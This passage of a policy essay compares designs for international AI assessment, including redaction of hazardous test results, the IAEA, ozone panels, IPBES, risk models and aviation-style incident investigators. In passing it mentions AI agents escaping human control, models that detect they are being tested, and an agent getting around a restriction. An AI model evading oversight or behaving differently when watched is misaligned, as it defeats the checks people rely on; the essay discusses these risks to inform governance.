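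*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a typical promise from one developer to publish its models' capabilities, test results and risk classification while minimising information hazards and protecting "commercially sensitive information". Both are legitimate reasons to withhold information, but the promise combines them, so a reader who finds a gap can't tell which one explains it. The assessors gave the developer 75 per cent for sharing results and wanted it to set its criteria for redaction in advance.

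*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the full transcript of a test may contain dangerous material. The statement that a model failed the test usually doesn't, so a company that publishes the bad result and withholds only the transcript is much more believable than one that withholds both. Sometimes the result itself is dangerous. For example, if the model's weights are already public, naming it as the most useful one for a weapon-maker could direct people to a model that nobody can recall.

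Several proposals would make such claims easier to check:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends third-party "attestations" for the most hazardous items. An outsider reads the details and confirms publicly that the company's account of them is accurate.
- *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would give developers only narrow rights to redact. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. For one METR report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information without requiring approval of the text.
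- *Epistemic Norms* would have a committee sign a form for each restriction. The form covers who could misuse the material, how much harm is plausible, whether partial release would be safe, what level of disclosure applies, and when somebody will look at the decision again.

The review date is probably the most useful of these ideas, since people tend to forget about secrets once the reason for them has gone. The committee is weaker than it looks because it includes the study's own lead researcher. In a company, the internal safety team can also sometimes replace the external expert, although the stronger claims still need a named outside reviewer. An assessment body would do better to choose members with no stake in the study.

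### Four ways to hold something back

| Remedy | What the public gets | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General findings only | The conclusion, without methods or names | Biology, where there may be no repair | Outsiders can't check it |
| Confidential annex | The conclusion, and notice that an annex exists | Cases where a few governments can act on the details | Leaks, and resentment among those left out |
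| Graded access | The conclusion, with more detail for vetted readers | Health laboratories and software maintainers | Somebody has to vet people across borders |
| Delayed release | Everything, but later | Software flaws that engineers can repair | Early leaks, and dangers that never expire |

The obvious default is to report findings in general terms, as both AI bodies already do. Readers lose the least when the evidence is public, because a determined critic can follow the references. If the evidence is secret, the body should at least state that it has left something out and who made that decision.

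Delaying publication works well for cybersecurity, and the UN panel could adopt the practice immediately by promising not to mention a software flaw until the maintainers have released a fix. Waiting doesn't make it safer to publish details of a pathogen, which will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today unless somebody develops a vaccine.

The other two remedies create a class of privileged readers, and that is awkward for a body that answers to 193 states.

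### Who would read the restricted part?

If the UN panel sent a confidential annex to all 193 member states, and each delegation independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^193, or about 86 per cent. With 35 recipients it would be 30 per cent, and with five it would be 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but sending an annex to every member state is close to publishing it a few days late. The annex would also go directly to any government that wanted the material for a weapons programme, a subject the panel isn't allowed to discuss.

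Sending the dangerous material to only a few governments would be safer but much harder to defend. The countries with the best claim to handle it securely are mostly those that already have AI institutes and intelligence agencies. The rest would be in Indonesia's position in 2012, and many disputes like that would undermine a panel that depends on its legitimacy with developing countries. Choosing recipients by their job is more promising, because a public-health laboratory or a national cybersecurity team may need details that a foreign ministry doesn't. But export controls would still apply, and somebody would have to decide whether to trust a laboratory in a country under sanctions.

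The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they see much that those countries want to keep secret. Under its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency may not pass on what it learns to other states or to the public, though it can give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions in a short statement but restricts access to the detailed report behind them.

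A country can also ask inspectors to study particularly sensitive designs on its own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. When Libya gave up its weapons programme, the agency sealed the bomb designs and they went to the United States, which already knew how to build such weapons.

Journalists regularly obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours of their circulation, and Iran has complained about these leaks for years. The reports' conclusions have still kept much of their authority because governments know that trained inspectors with legal rights of access have seen the evidence. The UN AI panel has no such inspectors or rights of access.

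The panel could still borrow the practice of reading sensitive material where it is already held. Two or three members without ties to the developer could study hazardous test results at a national institute or on the company's premises, take no copies, and sign a public statement of what the evidence supports. No delegation would receive an annex, so all 193 states would be equally excluded. Any details needed for a fix could go directly to the software maintainers or health authorities concerned. Governments would have to accept the word of a few named people, and would be more likely to do so if they had agreed on how to choose them before a dangerous result emerged.

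## What other designs could do the job better?

Governments have a panel on the ozone layer whose members they choose in advance but whose findings they can't edit. This is one of several designs an AI assessment could borrow from.

### Industry experts under a treaty

Three panels advise governments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone. They cover the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The treaty requires a review of its controls at least every four years, and governments can ask the panels for extra work in between, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*.

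The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel is the most relevant to AI because it has relied heavily on experts from industry. It has about 20 members, and specialist committees on subjects such as refrigeration and foams. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, governments nominate and appoint the members, who then take no instructions from a government or an employer. The panel passes its committees' reports to governments unchanged, apart from agreed corrections, and the reports must "reflect any minority views appropriately". An admiring history, *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), describes the advice as "unedited and uncensored for political convenience".

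Companies were less helpful before the treaty. In 1979, two American studies concluded that the US could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by at most 25 or 50 per cent at any price. Industry held most of the expertise, and nobody else knew enough to rebut its claims. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, companies that used CFCs urgently needed substitutes once the treaty required cuts of 50 per cent, so they sent good engineers to work on the problem together. The panel often found that countries could cut further and faster than people had believed, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious.

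The organisers chose experts who understood each other's technology but had different financial interests, so that rivals would challenge any company that exaggerated the merits of its own substitute. They took most of the first experts from companies that used CFCs and excluded the producers until 1990. An AI panel could similarly take its first experts from the banks, hospitals and software firms that buy AI models. These organisations lose money when the models fail, and their staff know where the failures occur.

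The panel's conflict-of-interest rules would also suit AI. Members declare their interests every year, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations. A member may keep a commercial secret, but must then say so and stay out of every discussion of the subject. The UN AI panel has published no such declarations.

The main weakness of this design is that companies need a reason to help. When participants in the ozone assessments thought they could block further controls, they seldom participated seriously, and the reports were weaker. No treaty limits AI in the way the Montreal Protocol limits CFCs, so a frontier developer has less reason to lend its best people. The questions are also harder, because nobody can test whether AI agents will escape human control in a way comparable to testing whether a refrigerator works without CFCs.

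### Smaller topics and wider knowledge

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. It approves its summaries line by line, like the IPCC. But it also assesses single topics, such as pollinators or invasive species, and a panel of 25 experts from different disciplines oversees its scientific work.

IPBES uses the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities alongside published research. An AI panel could similarly draw on the knowledge of users, who often notice a system's failures when researchers don't. For example, a nurse in Eritrea would probably spot a dangerous mistranslation into Tigrinya long before it appeared in a journal.

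Velasco and colleagues credit IPBES with changing how policymakers value nature, but note that reconciling different kinds of knowledge complicates its assessments and that it must constantly raise money. For AI, the bigger weakness is that it still requires government approval. Even its first assessment, a "fast-track" study of pollinators, took about two years. Critics also objected that the study's authors included employees of Bayer and Syngenta, which make pesticides that may harm bees.

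Wide participation doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture that criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected it, as Velasco and colleagues recount.

### Scientists organising themselves

The founders of the International Panel on the Information Environment wanted neither governments nor technology companies to run it. They launched it in 2023 and registered it as a charity in Zurich. It has more than 500 affiliated researchers from 75 countries and a secretariat of about ten. Permanent committees oversee methods, ethics and membership, and temporary panels study particular topics. The organisation has published an assessment of AI's effects on 50 elections, and it surveys experts every year.

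No government can delay these reports. The design's main weakness is that governments don't have to respond to them and companies don't have to supply data, though a friendly government can partly make up for this. The organisation's work on climate misinformation helped put the subject on the agenda of the UN climate conference in Brazil.

NeurIPS, the AI research conference, has a much larger audience of AI scientists. In October 2025, Bommasani proposed some cheap trials there: a year-round working group, a track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He suggested starting with two technical questions: which tests of AI models are sound enough for a law to rely on, and which models a law should cover. Many rules determine coverage by the amount of computing power used in training, but researchers disagree about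 how well this indicates risk.

These are good questions for AI researchers, and governments need the answers. Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already publishes research on policy and helps form scientific opinion through peer review. He also acknowledges the main weakness, that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and that many of its leaders and attendees come from that industry. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, which seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can decline one paper, but a consensus on which models a law should cover would affect most of the companies that pay for the conference.

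Singapore has tried the easier task of asking rivals what they want to study. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) began as a draft that the organisers based on the AI Safety Report and other recent research. More than 100 people from 13 countries commented on the draft and met for two days in May, and the final text came out in July. The participants included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all contributing in a personal capacity. The steering committee included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

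It is impressive that such people could agree, even on areas of mutual interest. They agreed, for example, to prioritise tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The text leaves out policy research and is meant to complement the AI Safety Report.

Its main weakness is that ministers learn more from it about what scientists would like to know than about what they already know. The document also warns that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible "within months or years", but gives no probability or dissenting view. The organisers looked for points of broad agreement, which should in principle have excluded contested claims, but an official still can't tell how many of the contributors believe the warning.

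### Frequent reports and majority votes

The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's 2025 plan for a UN panel would have produced far more reports than the panel does now. Morse and colleagues proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each, to cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its uses for sustainable development. Each group would publish a report and a six-month update every year. The central expert committee would combine these in an annual report, bringing the total to nine scheduled publications a year. The groups could also issue special reports at short notice and release their drafts before the committee had finished working on them.

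The central committee would exclude anyone with current ties to government or industry, but each working group could include up to three experts with current ties to industry or civil society. A separate industry council would comment on drafts. This seems a sensible compromise, because the people with the most to gain could explain the technology without controlling the final text.

The experts, like the council of states, would use supermajority voting. The central committee would approve the working groups' reports by two thirds and its own annual report by consensus. If the committee had 20 members, 14 could approve a working group's report over the objections of the other six.

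A body that reports every six months can't wait for every member to agree. But a vote of 14 to 6 may reflect who picked the experts more than it reflects the evidence, so the report should at least give the minority's reasons. Morse and colleagues want the report to include all credible positions, which would help. Voting seems better suited to questions of procedure. The ozone technology panel, for example, writes its reports by consensus but can exclude a member from a subject by a three-quarters vote.

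The plan's main weakness is its workload. It needs roughly 70 to 100 experts, and those in the working groups would meet every two weeks. The 40-member UN AI panel depended on donors to produce one report.

### Competing risk models

A risk model breaks a danger into steps and puts a number on each. A model of cyberattacks, for example, might multiply the number of attempts by the chance that one succeeds and by the damage a successful attack would do.

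The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI gives a novice a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the novice succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. But if the same skill decides all five, someone who can complete the first can complete the rest, and the chance is 50 per cent. Real risk models have the same problem, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is often good at others.

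*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends that several teams build models separately and that another body compare the results. Governments can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and when the models disagree, the comparison shows which assumption matters most. Two models' estimates of the damage from cyberattacks might also differ tenfold, while both show that faster software repairs would prevent more of it than better staff training. For a minister with a limited budget, that ranking may be more useful than the damage estimate.

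Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to check the models against. A body that compares models should therefore publish the whole spread of results rather than a single average. Agreement among the teams could still mislead if they all relied on the same test scores or used the same AI system in place of human experts. The main weaknesses of this design are its need for data and the lack of past cases.

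The IPCC has a similar structure, since it assesses models that independent groups have built. Workshop participants liked this but doubted that an AI body should copy the rest of the IPCC's design. They thought consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. An AI body would face similar pressure from companies and states with a lot to gain from making AI look safe. Jackson and colleagues also write that the IPCC has understated the pace of climate change. That claim is too sweeping, given the IPCC's fairly good record on temperature, but their worry about pressure is more convincing. They don't claim to have solved this problem, because a smaller body might avoid the pressure but struggle to win trust or get data.

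They do have useful suggestions for other parts of the process. The release of a much more capable model should prompt an update, even if none is scheduled. The general structure of a model could be public, while only trusted technical bodies would see the details that might help an attacker.

### An investigator for incidents

Unlike these designs, international aviation rules give investigators the right to find out what happened inside a company after something went wrong. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can send representatives. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators have legal access to the wreckage and flight recorders, and the rules limit the release of cockpit recordings. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days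 and aim to finish within a year. Participating countries have 60 days to comment on the final draft, and the investigators must either amend it to reflect a country's comments or, if that country wishes, attach them.

After the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, METR had to work within OpenAI's terms. An investigator with the powers of an aviation accident investigator could have examined the training records and questioned the managers. The AI assessments could then have drawn on the investigator's findings, as they do on published research.

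Many problems are too small for a full investigation but still worth knowing about. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it easier to confide in. The workshop participants cited the system as a model for AI, although they wanted an organisation independent of both government and industry to run the AI version. An engineer who saw an AI agent get around a restriction could report it to that organisation without having to tell a regulator or a journalist.

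An investigator's main weakness is that somebody has to grant its powers. Aviation has a treaty that nearly every country has joined, backed by national laws. For AI, the most important national laws would have to be American, and the United States currently opposes even the UN AI panel, which has no investigative powers.

Aviation's system also has failures. Ethiopia took more than three and a half years to finish its report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. American investigators agreed that the aircraft's software had contributed, but thought the report neglected the crew's performance. When the Ethiopian report left out their comments, they published them separately. Investigators can also study only what has already happened, so they could say little about whether AI will reduce employment over the next decade.

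### Do the two AI assessments already divide the work?

An investigator would work best as part of a division of labour, supplying evidence from inside companies to both the fast technical report and the slower intergovernmental one that Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such agreements and found that many researchers wanted the AI Safety Report to continue, with a focus on the risks of advanced AI.

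The two existing assessments overlap in part. The AI Safety Report leaves bias, privacy and copyright to others, and the UN AI panel covers human rights, languages and the skills that poorer countries need. That division is reasonable, but both also cover the capabilities of the newest models, cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel's first thematic brief, on AI agents breaking into company systems, could easily have been a Key Update to the AI Safety Report.

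They both report about once a year, so they don't divide the work by speed either. In 2026 the reports at least came out five months apart. In 2027 the panel's report should be ready for the Global Dialogue in early May, and a new AI Safety Report might appear before the Geneva summit in June. Governments could then get two reports within a few weeks and nothing for the rest of the year.

The two assessments share a chair, Bengio, so they are not independent enough to be useful as checks on each other, the way two risk models can be. He is also on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so a mistake of his could appear in all three documents. Having the same chair should at least make it easier to divide topics between the two assessments.

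The panel would do better to review the AI Safety Report's findings on the newest models than to repeat the work. It could tell all 193 member states which findings it accepts and where its members disagree. This matters because most of those states have no adviser on the AI Safety Report. Bengio would have to stand aside from that review because he would otherwise be judging his own report. The panel could spend the time it saved on subjects the report leaves out. Every few years, it could also produce a slower assessment with full outside review and written comments from governments.

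### How the designs compare

The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each design would work for AI if the design had the money and powers it needs, which is a large assumption for the investigator.

| Design | Speed | Access to data | Legitimacy | Treatment of dissent | Dangerous information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-style panel | Fair: a full assessment every four years, with extra reports on request | Good: industry experts bring it, if they expect regulation | Good: governments appoint the members | Good: reports must reflect minority views | Fair: meetings and drafts are private, but members come from rival firms |
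| IPBES | Poor: about two years or more, with government approval | Fair: users can report harms, but company records stay closed | Good: governments and local communities both take part | Fair: chapters can show it, but approval favours agreed wording | Poor: too many people see the drafts |
| Information-environment panel | Good: no government has to approve a report | Poor: companies have no duty to help | Fair: researchers from 75 countries, but no mandate from governments | Fair: surveys show the range of views, but not always the reasons | Poor: a small charity would struggle to protect secrets |
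| NeurIPS | Fair: a yearly conference, with a working group in between | Fair: company researchers attend, but can't share everything | Fair: scientists respect it, but industry helps to fund it | Good: it would hold debates and surveys | Poor: the conference has thousands of attendees |
| Singapore Consensus | Good: two months from meeting to publication | Fair: developers' staff contribute what they choose | Fair: American and Chinese companies take part, but only 13 countries | Poor: it looks for points of agreement | Good: a research agenda needs few details |
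| Oxford plan | Good: nine scheduled reports a year | Fair: an industry council could share data, but wouldn't have to | Good: the General Assembly elects the council of states | Good: reports include all credible positions | Poor: early public drafts leave little time for checks |
| Competing risk models | Fair: new evidence prompts updates, but few teams can do the work | Fair: developers could supply their own models for others to test | Fair: outsiders can challenge the assumptions, but few can follow the mathematics | Good: the comparison shows why models differ | Good: only trusted bodies see the sensitive details |
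| Incident investigator | Fair: early findings in a month, but a full report can take years | Good: it has a legal right to records | Fair: other countries may distrust the one in charge | Good: countries can attach their comments | Good: the law protects sensitive records |
| Fast report, slow report and investigator | Good: urgent findings don't wait for governments | Good: the investigator can obtain company records | Good: every government can comment on the slow report | Fair: readers have to reconcile several texts | Good: the investigator can keep the details and publish the lesson |
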